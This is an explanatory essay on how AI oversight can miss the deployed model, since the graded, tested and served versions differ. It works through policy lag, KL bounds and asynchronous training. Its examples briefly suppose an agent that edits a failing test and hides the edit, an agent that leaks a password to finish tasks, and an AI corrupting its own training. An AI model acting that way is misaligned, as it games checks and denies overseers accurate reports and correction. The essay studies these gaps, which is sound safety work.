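# Which version of a model does oversight cover? Differences between the sampled, trained, evaluated and deployed policy

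## The four versions of a model and the claim that links them

Oversight of an AI model means the checks people place on what it learns and does. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, grade a model's answers during training, test the model before release and monitor its activity once the public can use it. These checks happen at different times, and the model changes between them. People call every version "the model", but the version graded during training is usually earlier than the one tested for safety, and the one that replies to users may differ from both.

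A hypothetical release shows how the four versions differ. A developer trains a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives scores for them and is updated to score higher. The developer numbers each version by how many updates it has had, starting from version 0. Version 100 writes a batch of answers. By the time their scores come back, training has reached version 108, so the update from those answers is applied to version 108 and produces version 109. Testers later examine version 900, but the developer keeps training and releases version 940. To save memory, the company's servers run version 940 in a number format with fewer bits than the one used in training. The sampled policy is therefore version 100, the trained policy is version 108, the evaluated policy is version 900, and the deployed policy is version 940 as the servers run it.

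### From a policy to an update

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Given some text, it uses these weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The situation is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the thermostat receives a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches the heater at random, but after many trials it settles on a policy such as "on below 70°F, off otherwise". For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

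A snapshot, or checkpoint, is a file of the model's weights saved at one moment of training, such as version 100. To get answers from the model, the developer loads this file into an inference engine, which is software built to generate text quickly. This running copy is the sampler. A second copy, the trainer, runs on different software and is the one whose weights change. The sampler generates tokens one at a time until an answer is complete, and one complete answer is a rollout. When the model works as an agent, a rollout also includes its tool calls and whatever the tools returned (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*).

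Each rollout then receives a numerical score called a reward. For a maths problem, a program can compare the final answer with the known one. When a program can't check the answer, developers often use a reward model, a separate network trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer.

A reward on its own says little, since a correct answer to an easy question is nothing special. The useful quantity is the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than some average. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, a training method from the chip company NVIDIA, simply subtract the mean reward of the batch. The common alternative that Gholipour and colleagues describe compares answers to the same question and divides by their spread:

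advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a small constant)

Suppose the sampler generates eight answers to one problem, two of them right, and each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

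The policy-gradient update turns advantages into changed weights. For each token in a rollout, the trainer works out which small change to the weights would make that token more likely, and multiplies the change by the advantage. Tokens from good answers become more probable and tokens from bad answers less so. The reason this works takes two lines. Write p(y) for the probability that the current weights give to an answer y, and R(y) for the reward of that answer. The average reward is

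J = Σ p(y) R(y),

with the sum running over every possible answer. The gradient of p(y), meaning the direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest, equals p(y) times the gradient of log p(y). It follows that

∇J = Σ p(y) R(y) ∇log p(y).

Nobody can sum over every possible answer. But the right-hand side is an average in which each answer counts in proportion to how often the policy would write it, so the developer can let the policy write a few hundred answers and average over those. (Subtracting the mean reward first leaves the expected direction alone and makes the estimate less noisy.)

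In that formula, p is both the policy that writes the answers and the policy whose probabilities the update changes. In the imaginary release, these are two different versions, 100 and 108.

Developers accept that gap because generating answers is slow. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which generation took from roughly 70% to over 90% of each training step when the trainer waited for every answer to finish. In their own smaller measurements, on shorter answers, the share was 49% to 58%. A few very long answers can hold up a whole batch and leave chips idle. Many developers therefore run the sampler and trainer at the same time and periodically send the sampler fresh weights. The policy lag is the number of updates by which the sampler's weights are behind the trainer's. The lag of eight in the example is realistic. Hu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model for 1,450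 updates at about that lag. Unlike the batch in the example, a real batch can mix rollouts from several snapshots, in which case no single version wrote all of it.

### Why a version number does not fix the policy

It would be natural to think that two copies of version 940 must behave alike, since they share every weight. They need not. The simplest counterexample is temperature, a setting that controls how adventurous the sampling is, and *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) writes it out. The model gives each candidate token a raw score z, and the probability of the token is

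exp(z/T) / Σ exp(z/T),

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all candidates. Take two candidates with probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 1.5 the same weights give about 81% and 19%, and at 0.5 about 99% and 1%. Those are three policies from one file.

The sampler and trainer also differ because their software does arithmetic differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call this the numerical discrepancy. Together, the numerical discrepancy and the policy lag make up the whole difference between sampler and trainer, called the training-inference mismatch. The sampler and trainer would therefore still be two different policies even if there were no lag.

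*EPRO* (2026), which proposes a training method, distinguishes the training policy (the weights as the trainer runs them) from the execution policy (the same weights as the inference engine runs them). Its stated aim is for updates to raise the average reward of the execution policy. That seems the right target, because users only use the model through an inference engine. But the trainer cannot directly observe the execution policy between synchronisations. Observing it after every update would require the developer to copy the weights to the inference engine each time and run extra computation there.

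### Why a policy is not yet a served system

A chatbot is a system that contains more than a policy. When a user types a question, routing software may first choose which of several models should receive it. The system then puts the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the question and may also add retrieved documents. The policy then writes a response, which a filter may still block. The policy determines how likely each next token is, given a text, while the rest of the system determines which text goes in, which policy receives it and what the user sees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, makes the same distinction. It describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

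Any of these parts can change after release. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes into three layers. Changes at the model layer alter the weights or store them in fewer bits, as the imaginary developer did. Changes at the system layer affect system prompts, filters, retrieval, tools or routing. At the surface layer, a chatbot may differ from the API of the same name, or one model may replace another mid-conversation. The paper also distinguishes a family name such as "GPT-5", which covers a product line, from a snapshot identifier, which refers to one unchanging artifact. A customer who knows only the family name can't tell whether version 940 or a later one, such as version 960, is answering.

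Even careful safety documents can leave unclear what counts as part of the model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They explain in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the published case did not describe the system in a way that settled what "AI model" meant. The term could have meant the language model alone or the model together with its long-term memory, tools, guardrails and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent).

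### Grading, testing and monitoring

The *International AI Safety Report* separates safeguards applied to a model during development from those that monitor it in use, and divides the development safeguards into training methods and testing methods. Each of these three kinds of oversight applies to a different version of the model.

| Kind of oversight | What it does | Version it touches in the example |
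|---|---|---|
| Grading | shapes the model | scores answers from version 100, changes version 108 |
| Testing | measures the model | version 900 |
| Monitoring | watches the model in use | version 940, as the servers run it |

Grading is unusual because it assesses the output of one version but changes a later one. If version 100 writes a dangerous answer and the grader penalises it, the penalty lowers the probability of that answer in version 108, whether or not version 108 was still likely to write it.

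Testing changes no weights by itself. Testers give a fixed snapshot questions and tasks, or attack it to see what it can be made to do, and record the results. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how these results feed back into a training run. Periodic evaluations help developers decide whether to continue training, revise the setup or accept a version, and audits help them find unsafe behaviour that good capability scores can conceal. The *International AI Safety Report* likewise describes developers alternating between training and testing until the results are good enough. The forty updates between versions 900 and 940 may well have been made in response to the tests. When testers report a flaw and the developer trains it away, the test report describes the model as it was before the repair.

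Monitoring applies to live traffic. A monitor can read what users type, what the model replies, the reasoning it writes out before replying, or its activations, the internal numbers it computes along the way. Many monitors are themselves trained models, so a monitor may have been trained on a different version from the one it monitors. Suppose the developer trained a small classifier to recognise harmful requests from the activations of version 900. After release, it has to read activations from version 940, computed in a different number format. A similar mismatch arises with reward models during training. In the basic recipe that Lambert sets out, the developer trains the reward model on human preferences before reinforcement learning begins, then uses it to score the outputs of version 100 and perhaps version 900.

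### The argument in five premises

Developers rarely write out in full why grading, testing and monitoring should give anyone confidence in the product. The short form is that a deployed model is safe because it was trained and tested under oversight. Spelled out, the argument needs at least these premises:

1. The graded answers come from the policy that the trainer is updating.
2. The update improves the policy that will run.
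3. The tested snapshot represents the released model.
4. The released model represents the served system.
5. Monitors and reward models fitted to one version still work on the next.

The first is a mathematical condition. Li and colleagues start by noting that on-policy reinforcement learning, the kind in the derivation above, assumes that the current policy generated the training answers. The second is needed because the trainer computes its update for one engine and users get the output of another. Much public policy depends on the third and fourth. Abraham and Bucknall observe that safety evaluations, system cards (developers' reports on a model's safety), companies' scaling policies and legal duties to monitor products after sale all assume that someone outside the company could link the evaluated model to the deployed one. The fifth covers the instruments of oversight.

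"Represents" is the least precise word in this list. Versions 900 and 940 will differ, but a developer only needs a particular finding to carry over from one to the other. Whether it does depends on the finding as well as on how far apart the two policies are. For example, the two versions might refuse the same requests about weapons and still differ noticeably at algebra. The third premise would then hold for a test report on weapons refusals but fail for one on algebra.

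The premises also aren't equally important. If testers could try every possible request on the served system itself, the first two would hardly matter, because it would make no difference how the weights were produced. But real tests cover a tiny share of possible requests. For the rest, confidence has to come from training, on the assumption that good grades on some answers led to good behaviour on others, and from monitors that catch what training and tests both missed. A false premise therefore removes one reason for confidence but may leave others, and it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. If version 940 handles requests for malware differently from version 900, the developer can no longer rely on the test result for those requests, but version 940 may still refuse all of them.

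## When a finding about one policy holds for another

Suppose testers run version 900 of a model on 3,000 coding tasks, chosen at random from the kind that users send, and it never leaks a password. The developer then releases version 940. How much can the testers infer about version 940 from the clean result?

Even for version 900, finding no leaks in 3,000 independent tests does not prove that the leak rate is zero. If the true rate were a, the chance of that result would be (1 − a)^3000, which falls to 5% when a is about 0.1%. The 95% upper bound on the leak rate is therefore about 0.1%, because at any higher rate the testers would have had a better than 95% chance of catching at least one leak. To apply this bound to version 940, the developer needs a measure of how differently the two policies behave.

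### Two measures of difference

Write P(y) for the probability that the tested policy gives to an answer y, and Q(y) for the probability that the other policy gives to it. The total variation distance is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

with the sum running over every possible answer. It equals the largest difference in probability that the two policies can give to any single event. "The answer leaks a password" is such an event, so the leak rate of the other policy can exceed that of the tested policy by at most the total variation distance. If the distance is 0.01, the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. A distance of 0.01 sounds small, but it has made the bound eleven times as high.

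Total variation distance is awkward to work with for long answers. Nobody can sum over every possible answer, and the per-token distances don't add up to the distance for the whole. KL divergence is easier to handle:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) ln(Q(y)/P(y)).

For each answer, the logarithm measures how much more likely Q is to write it than P is, and the sum averages this over the answers that Q writes. The divergence is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero only when the two policies are identical.

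The KL divergence between two policies depends on which policy's probabilities are used for the averaging. In the temperature example, the two options for the token have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, and about 81% and 19% at 1.5. The KL divergence is about 0.031 nats when averaged with the first pair of probabilities and 0.037 with the second. The total variation distance is 0.09 in either order.

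Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL/2).

Total variation is symmetric, so the inequality holds with the KL divergence taken in either direction, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. In the temperature example, the two directions give upper limits of 0.12 and 0.14 on the total variation, and its true value is 0.09.

### From one token to a whole answer

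The advantage of KL is that it adds up over tokens. Write c for the context at some position, meaning the prompt and all the text so far, and let small p and q stand for the two policies' next-token probabilities. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum:

ln(Q(y)/P(y)) = Σ ln(q(token | c) / p(token | c)),

with one term for each position in the answer. Now average both sides over the answers that Q writes. The left side becomes KL(Q‖P). On the right, each term becomes the KL between the two next-token distributions, averaged over the contexts that Q reaches at that position. So the KL of a whole answer is the sum of the expected per-token KLs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a sampler and a trainer.

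The derivation assumes that both policies receive the same prompts equally often. The probability of each prompt then appears in both P and Q and cancels. For an agent, the tools must also respond the same way to the same actions. If users send version 940 different tasks from the ones the testers chose, the test result may not apply to those tasks, even if the two policies are very close.

Suppose the per-token KL between versions 940 and 900 averages 0.0001 nats over a 10,000-token answer. The KL for the whole answer is then 1 nat. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to √0.5, or about 0.71, so the leak rate could be as high as 71%.

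A sharper bound uses the fact that leaks are rare on the tested version. Sort all answers into leaks and non-leaks. This throws away detail, and throwing away detail cannot increase a KL divergence. If a is the leak rate of the tested policy and b that of the other,

b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) ≤ KL(Q‖P).

With a = 0.001 and b = 0.22, the first term is 0.22 × ln 220, about 1.187, and the second is 0.78 × ln(0.78/0.999), about −0.193. They add up to 0.994, just inside the limit of 1 nat. So a rate of at most 0.1% on version 900 is compatible with a rate of about 22% on version 940. If the whole-answer KL is 0.01 nats instead, the highest compatible rate on version 940 is about 0.8%.

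| Answer length at 0.0001 nats per token | Whole-answer KL | Highest leak rate by Pinsker | Highest leak rate from KL(other‖tested) | Highest leak rate from KL(tested‖other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.01 nats | 7.2% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.1 nats | 22% | 3.7% | 10% |
| 10,000 tokens | 1 nat | 71% | 22% | 64% |

The last two columns differ because of the direction of the KL. To estimate KL(other‖tested), the developer must have version 940 write fresh answers and then compute how probable both versions find them. Using version 940 to score the answers that version 900 wrote during the tests takes less compute, but it estimates KL(tested‖other), which supports only the weaker bound. This estimate can also miss failures, because the newer policy can go wrong in contexts that the older one seldom reached. In the training experiments of Li, Zhou and Lan, some runs collapsed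 without any sign of it in a KL measured on the sampler's own text.

The version numbers are no substitute for measuring how far a policy has moved, because forty small updates may move it less than four large ones. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies the group-comparison method of training and uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the error that stale answers introduce into an update. The bound grows with the lag multiplied by the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and it returns to zero whenever the sampler gets fresh weights. It assumes that the KL grows no faster than the square of the distance the weights have moved. It limits only the size of the error, which may push the model in a good or a bad direction.

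### Reweighting old answers

A developer can also correct the old results exactly instead of relying on bounds. The importance ratio of an answer, w(y) = Q(y)/P(y), is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Multiplying each old result by its ratio gives the right average for the new policy, because P(y) × w(y) = Q(y). The only condition is that the old policy had some chance of producing every answer the new one might produce.

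In the temperature example, raising the temperature to 1.5 gives the unlikely token a ratio of 1.9 and the likely one a ratio of 0.9. The old policy picks them 10% and 90% of the time, so the average ratio is 0.19 + 0.81 = 1, as it must be. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios, which can become very large when the answer is long. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), the documentation of a training library, gives the example of a ratio of 1.1 at every token. The product is about 2.6 after 10 tokens and about 13,780 after 100. A few answers with enormous ratios can then outweigh all the others, so the corrected average depends on whether the sample includes one.

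The effective sample size measures how much information remains. For n answers, it is

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which for large samples is close to n divided by the average of w². If all the ratios are equal, n_eff is n. If one ratio dwarfs the rest, n_eff is close to 1. At the higher temperature, the average of w² is 0.1 × 1.9² + 0.9 × 0.9² = 1.09 per token, so one such token costs only about 8% of the sample. But the factors multiply. After 50 tokens like this one, 3,000 tests are worth about 40, and after 100 they are worth about half a test.

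Smaller differences between policies reduce the effective sample size less. Li, Zhou and Lan show that if the logarithms of the ratios follow a bell curve, the effective sample size is multiplied by e^(−2 KL). At a KL divergence of 1 nat, 3,000 tests would be worth about 400. The loss can be larger with real ratios. When they trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters on answers from a stale sampler, a few tokens had very large ratios, and the effective sample size per token fell below one half at step 11, three steps earlier than the bell curve predicted. At the same step, importance weighting stopped keeping the model close to one trained on fresh answers.

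Li notes that developers can correct each token separately instead. This keeps the importance weights manageable but leaves a bias that can grow with the square of the answer's length. Correcting the whole answer at once removes this bias but makes the estimate noisy again. Training systems usually compromise by capping large ratios or dropping the answers that have them.

Reweighting can't change the result of the password test, because the testers saw no leaks. Every ratio multiplies a zero, so the corrected leak rate is zero no matter how much version 940 has changed. The only sign that this estimate may be unreliable is a low effective sample size. 400 tests without a leak support an upper bound of roughly 0.7% on the leak rate, but this assumes that the rare, heavily weighted answers are no more likely to leak than the rest.

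### When one action changes the next situation

Knowing that two policies are close is useful for carrying a test result across, but it doesn't tell the developer whether an update helped. Reinforcement learning has an exact formula for that, the performance difference lemma. Score an answer 1 if it is safe and 0 if it leaks a password, and let J be a policy's average score. Suppose the new policy Q is partway through an answer, and let V be the average score if the old policy P took over from there. As Q writes, V rises and falls with each token, and it ends at the answer's actual score. The change in V at each token is that token's advantage over the old policy's average choice. These changes add up to the final score minus the starting value of V, which averages J(P). Therefore

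J(Q) − J(P) = the sum, over positions, of the average advantage of the tokens that Q writes.

*Performance Difference Lemma*, a university lecture note, gives both this fixed-length form and the original one for endless tasks, which comes from *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002).

The averages are over contexts that the new policy reaches, while the trainer only has answers that the old policy wrote. So the trainer estimates the improvement on the old policy's contexts instead. Call the resulting prediction of the new policy's score L(Q). It is accurate for very small updates and gets worse as the two policies drift into different situations. Kakade and Langford bounded the error for new policies that follow the old one most of the time and switch to an improved one with a small probability. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust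 Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to any pair of policies:

J(Q) ≥ L(Q) − 4εγα² / (1 − γ)².

Here α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next actions in any situation, and ε is the largest advantage, ignoring its sign. The discount factor γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. Suppose γ is 0.99, so that about 100 steps matter, and α is 0.01. The penalty is then 3.96ε, almost four times the largest advantage, and the bound guarantees an improvement only if the update's predicted gain is larger than that.

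Schulman and colleagues recognised that steps small enough to satisfy the theory would be too small to be useful. They also could not check the distance in every situation, so their practical method limits the average KL instead, which they call a heuristic. Later papers gave this heuristic some support. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) used Pinsker's inequality to show that limiting the average KL also limits the average total variation distance, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) bounded how much worse a policy could become after such an update.

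The classical bound grows with the square of an answer's length, so it becomes much looser for long answers from language models. Li, Liu and colleagues work out a case with answers of 4,096 tokens, a maximum reward of 1 and a KL of at most 0.0001 nats at any token. The classical bound on the error is then 1,677. They derive several tighter bounds, and the best of them, which uses further assumptions about the whole answer, gives 4.1. Both figures are too large to be useful, because the reward cannot exceed 1. One of their bounds, which depends only on the KL at the token where it is largest, would fall below 1 if that KL were under about 0.000003 nats.

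Yet in that same example the total variation distance between whole answers is 0.05, so the average rewards of the two policies cannot differ by more than 0.05. This is consistent with the limit of 4.1, which applies to the error in the trainer's prediction of the change in reward, not to the change itself. A developer can therefore have good grounds for carrying a test result from one version to the next (the third premise of the safety argument) but almost no mathematical assurance that the update between them was an improvement (the second premise).

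The effect of reaching new situations is easiest to see in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert. For example, a driving program might be trained only on recordings of a good driver, which never show a car halfway off the road. If a mistake puts the program there, it has no training for the situation and may make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors can compound until they grow with the square of the task's length. A learner that errs with probability ε in the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps.

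The square is easiest to see in the extreme case where a learner never recovers from a mistake. With an error rate of 0.1% per step and 100 steps, independent mistakes would average 0.1 per task. If the first mistake ruins every later step, the average is about 4.9, because that mistake is about equally likely to come at any step and so spoils about half the task on average.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner performs the task, the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the right action, and the learner then trains on all the examples collected so far. This repeats many times, so the supervision covers the learner's own situations. The extra loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task, as long as the expert could recover from any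 single mistake with little loss. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task even for the expert, the extra loss can again grow with the square of the task's length.

An agent trained on grades of an older version's work is in a similar position to the driving program. The graders saw the files version 100 opened and the errors it ran into. If version 940 runs into different problems, those grades are little evidence of how it will handle them.

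### Are the bounds too pessimistic?

An engineer could fairly object that a jump from 0.1% to 22% is absurd. The mathematics allows it, but only if version 940 spends its entire difference from version 900 on leaking passwords, and real updates seldom aim at failures. The objection can be made exact with importance ratios:

leak rate of Q = leak rate of P × average ratio among the answers that leak.

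The average ratio over all answers is 1. If the change between versions is unrelated to leaking, the average among leaking answers is also about 1, so the leak rate stays about the same. For the leak rate to reach 22%, version 940 would have to make leaking answers about 220 times as likely on average.

KL is a poor guide to harm because it counts harmless changes as much as harmful ones. Suppose version 900 began a tenth of its answers with a heading, version 940 begins all of them with one, and the two are otherwise the same. The KL from the new version to the old is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. That is more than twice the amount that allowed a leak rate of 22%, even though the model's handling of passwords need not have changed. The engineer is probably right about broad changes of this kind and about small rounding errors, since there is no obvious reason for these to make leaks more likely.

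But a serious change in behaviour can also produce only a small KL. Raising the leak rate from 0.1% to 10% requires only 0.37 nats, a sixth of the KL from the headings. A customer who fine-tunes a model to stop refusing certain requests deliberately concentrates the change on the behaviour that the safety tests measured. A developer may do something similar by accident, for example by rewarding an agent for finishing tasks that it can finish faster with a leaked password. In both cases, there is no reason to expect the average ratio among the failures to be near 1.

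Rare situations are another exception. Li, Liu and colleagues prove this with a simple construction in which two policies agree everywhere except in one context, where their KL is 1 nat. If that context comes up once in 100,000 answers, the average KL is 0.00001 nats, and making the context rarer brings the average as close to zero as one likes. In that context, the leak rate could still have risen from 0.1% to 22%. Ordinary users would almost never encounter the problem, but an attacker who discovered it could send the same request repeatedly, which would break the assumption that both policies receive the same prompts.

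A change in a policy can start out concentrated on a few tokens and later spread across the whole answer. In one of Li, Zhou and Lan's runs, the 1% of tokens with the largest policy lag accounted for 78% of the total lag at step 5 but only 11% at step 40. However, the model was learning arithmetic puzzles, and the result doesn't show whether the affected tokens in a safety test would be the dangerous ones.

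Long agent tasks weaken the objection for a different reason. Raising a failure's probability from 0.1% to 100% takes a KL of ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. At 0.0001 nats per token, a task reaches that total after about 69,000 tokens, and beyond that length the KL places no limit on the leak rate. The actual rate may well be lower, but there is less reason to expect this than in a short task. One changed action early in a task can lead the agent to different files and errors, as in the driving example. A change unrelated to passwords may therefore still bring the agent to a place where it can leak one.

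The average ratio among leaking answers would settle the matter, but the testers cannot compute it because they saw no leaks in 3,000 tests. The fewer failures there are in the original test, the less evidence it provides about whether a later change has made failures more likely. A developer who wants to rely on the engineer's reply therefore needs other evidence, such as a description of what the update was meant to change, answers collected from known attacks, or new tests of version 940.

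### One policy or a sequence of policies

A bound such as "version 900 leaks in at most 0.1% of tasks" applies to one fixed policy. DAgger instead guarantees that some policy in the sequence of trained versions performs well, and that a version picked at random does so on average. This guarantee doesn't extend to the last version in particular, so a developer who ships the newest version would still have to check it.

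*Low Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) describes a setting in which a guarantee about the sequence of versions would be enough. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions and only about its average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the inputs change, the model may behave badly for a while. Its mistakes then become training data and the next version does better, so the total damage stays small without anyone having to show that one version's test results hold for the next.

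Christiano gives this a formal bound. Let B be the most that one bad decision can cost, and let k be the delay, in decisions, before feedback on a decision can affect the deployed model. The aim is that over D decisions, the total loss compared with an aligned model is at most a constant times

B k √D.

The total loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks. If the constant is 1 and the delay is 1,000 decisions, the average loss after a million decisions could still be B, the worst possible. After 100 million decisions it is at most a tenth of B, and after 10 billion at most a hundredth. The delay does the same kind of damage as policy lag in training. If feedback takes twice as long to reach the model, the bound on the total loss doubles.

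Mathematicians have proved bounds of this form for convex problems, whose loss has a single bowl-shaped valley. Christiano acknowledges that these proofs don't cover neural networks, whose loss is not convex, but expects something similar to hold for them on heuristic grounds. The argument also assumes an objective that distinguishes good decisions from bad ones. Without one, Christiano warns, a world of small decisions could still deteriorate through thousands of steps that nobody understood.

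The more basic limit is that a good average over many versions is enough only if mistakes are low-stakes, meaning that they can be corrected later. Leaking one test password may be low-stakes, because the company can change the password and retrain the model. Leaking the key to a hospital's patient records is not, because no later version can undo it. An AI that could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training would break the assumption altogether, because there might be no next round of corrections. Where harms like these are possible, each version needs its own evidence before release.

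The low-stakes argument also requires retraining to continue after release. If the developer freezes version 940 and stops grading its answers, its mistakes no longer lead to improvements. It will keep making them at the same rate for as long as people use it, so the developer again needs a bound for one fixed policy.

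## Training on answers written by another version

The first premise of the safety argument is that the graded answers come from the policy that the trainer is updating. Many developers deliberately train on answers from an earlier version instead, because waiting for answers from the current one leaves expensive chips idle. How much this weakens oversight depends on how old the answers are when the trainer uses them and how much the policy has changed since they were written.

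### How an answer falls behind

An inference engine is efficient only when it writes many answers at once. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the output per second of a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100 chip rose almost in proportion to the number of answers it wrote at once, up to about 128. The few long answers that hold up a batch therefore use only a fraction of the chip's capacity. Adding chips doesn't help much, since each gets fewer answers to write. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports that an update on six chips took 97 seconds when writing and training alternated, and 26 seconds when they ran at the same time.

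Developers often have a model write one large batch of answers, then spread the batch over several updates. The first update uses fresh answers, but the eighth uses answers that are seven updates old. According to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most large systems still alternate between writing and training on a fixed batch. So even training that developers call synchronous can use answers written by an older version of the model. In *Align and Filter* (2026), scores on grade-school maths problems fell as the number of updates per batch rose from one.

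In a fully asynchronous system, nothing waits for the whole batch. Take the imaginary release again. The sampler loads version 100 and starts an answer. Meanwhile the trainer works through answers that finished earlier, and it has reached version 103 by the time this one is complete. The answer gets its score and joins a pool of finished answers. The trainer makes five more updates before it takes this answer out of the pool, so the score changes version 108. The lag is eight: three updates while the sampler was writing and five while the answer waited. Li, Ling and colleagues call the two parts generation staleness and waiting staleness:

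lag = (version at completion − version that wrote the answer) + (version at use − version at completion).

Waiting and generation staleness have different causes. Waiting depends on the size of the pool. If the pool holds 1,280 finished answers and each update uses 256, an answer waits about five updates. The developer could throw away the surplus without slowing the trainer, which already has all the answers it can use. Generation staleness depends mainly on how long the answer takes to write, so a developer who discards the oldest answers will mostly discard the longest ones, which tend to come from harder problems.

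Li, Ling and colleagues therefore based how much they discarded on the surplus in the pool, and reduced the penalty for generation staleness when the newer policy still gave the text similar probabilities. With an 8-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 41.3% on six sets of maths problems, compared with 36.3% for asynchronous training without the filter and 41.1% for synchronous training. Each figure is from the best evaluation in the first 300 updates.

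A filter of this kind affects oversight because it determines which behavior gets graded. If the developer drops every answer above a certain age, few of the graded examples will be long agent tasks, which give an agent the most chances to do damage.

### One answer from several versions

To reduce the lag that builds up during generation, Piché and colleagues have the sampler pause between two tokens after each update, load the new weights and continue its unfinished answers. Suppose an answer runs to 8,000 tokens and new weights arrive every 1,000 tokens. Version 100 writes the first 1,000 tokens, version 101 the next 1,000, and so on up to version 107. If the trainer uses the answer immediately, at version 108, the first 1,000 tokens are eight updates old and the last 1,000 are one update old, for an average lag of 4.5 updates. If version 100 had written the whole answer, every token would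 be eight updates old.

The price is that no single version wrote the answer. Its probability is a product of eight pieces:

P(y) = p₁₀₀(piece 1) × p₁₀₁(piece 2 | piece 1) × … × p₁₀₇(piece 8 | pieces 1 to 7).

No snapshot on the developer's disk has this policy, and even the individual pieces may not match a snapshot. To save work, an inference engine stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed. After the weights change, those stored results still come from the older versions. Piché and colleagues keep them because recomputing them takes time. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a 250-billion-parameter model from the Korean company Upstage, describes recomputing them every time the weights change.

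Piché and colleagues measured how far such a mixture is from the newest version. They saved a snapshot of a 7-billion-parameter model after every update and rebuilt the mixed policy, with lags of up to 32 updates and answers of up to 2,048 tokens. At three stages of training, the mixture stayed close to the newest version in KL divergence. Answers written entirely by an old version were further away, and the distance grew with the lag. Using the outdated stored results made only a slight difference. In their main training run, some tokens were more than 50,000 answers old, which is about 49 updates at 1,024 answers each. Yet the effective sample size was similar to that of ordinary training with eight updates per batch. The age of the oldest token is therefore a poor measure of how far the whole answer is from the current policy.

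Mixed answers are harder to interpret as evidence about a model's character. Suppose version 100 edits a failing test early in a task, and version 106 writes a closing summary that leaves this out. Version 106 might never have edited the test, and version 100 might have admitted the edit. The transcript shows cheating and concealment, but perhaps no single version would have done both. The opposite can also happen, when a newer version corrects what an older one did wrong. In either case, the grader gives one score, which applies to all 8,000 tokens.

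### How developers limit the lag

Training on another version's output predates chatbots. IMPALA, a 2018 system for training agents on video games, used separate programs to play and to learn, and corrected for the difference between their policies with capped importance ratios. Each playing program kept the same weights for a whole episode. SEED RL (2019) removed that restriction, so several versions of the policy could choose moves in one game. Piché and colleagues recount that OpenAI trained its Dota 2 system asynchronously in 2019.

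The usual starting point for language models is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each token's current probability with its probability under an older policy. If a token from a good answer has already become, say, 20% more likely, PPO stops pushing it up. Ordinary PPO uses the older policy both to correct for the data having been written by a different policy and as a reference point that the new policy should stay close to. When the data is stale, the reference point is stale too, so PPO keeps the new policy close to a much older version. Decoupled PPO, which Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman proposed in *Batch Size-Invariance for Policy Optimization* (2022), still uses the policy that wrote the data for the correction, but uses a more recent version as the reference point.

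AReaL, a 2025 system, applied this to language models that generate answers while they are being trained. It also limits how far generation can get ahead of training, and it trains on the oldest finished answers first.

More recent systems differ in what they count as too old:

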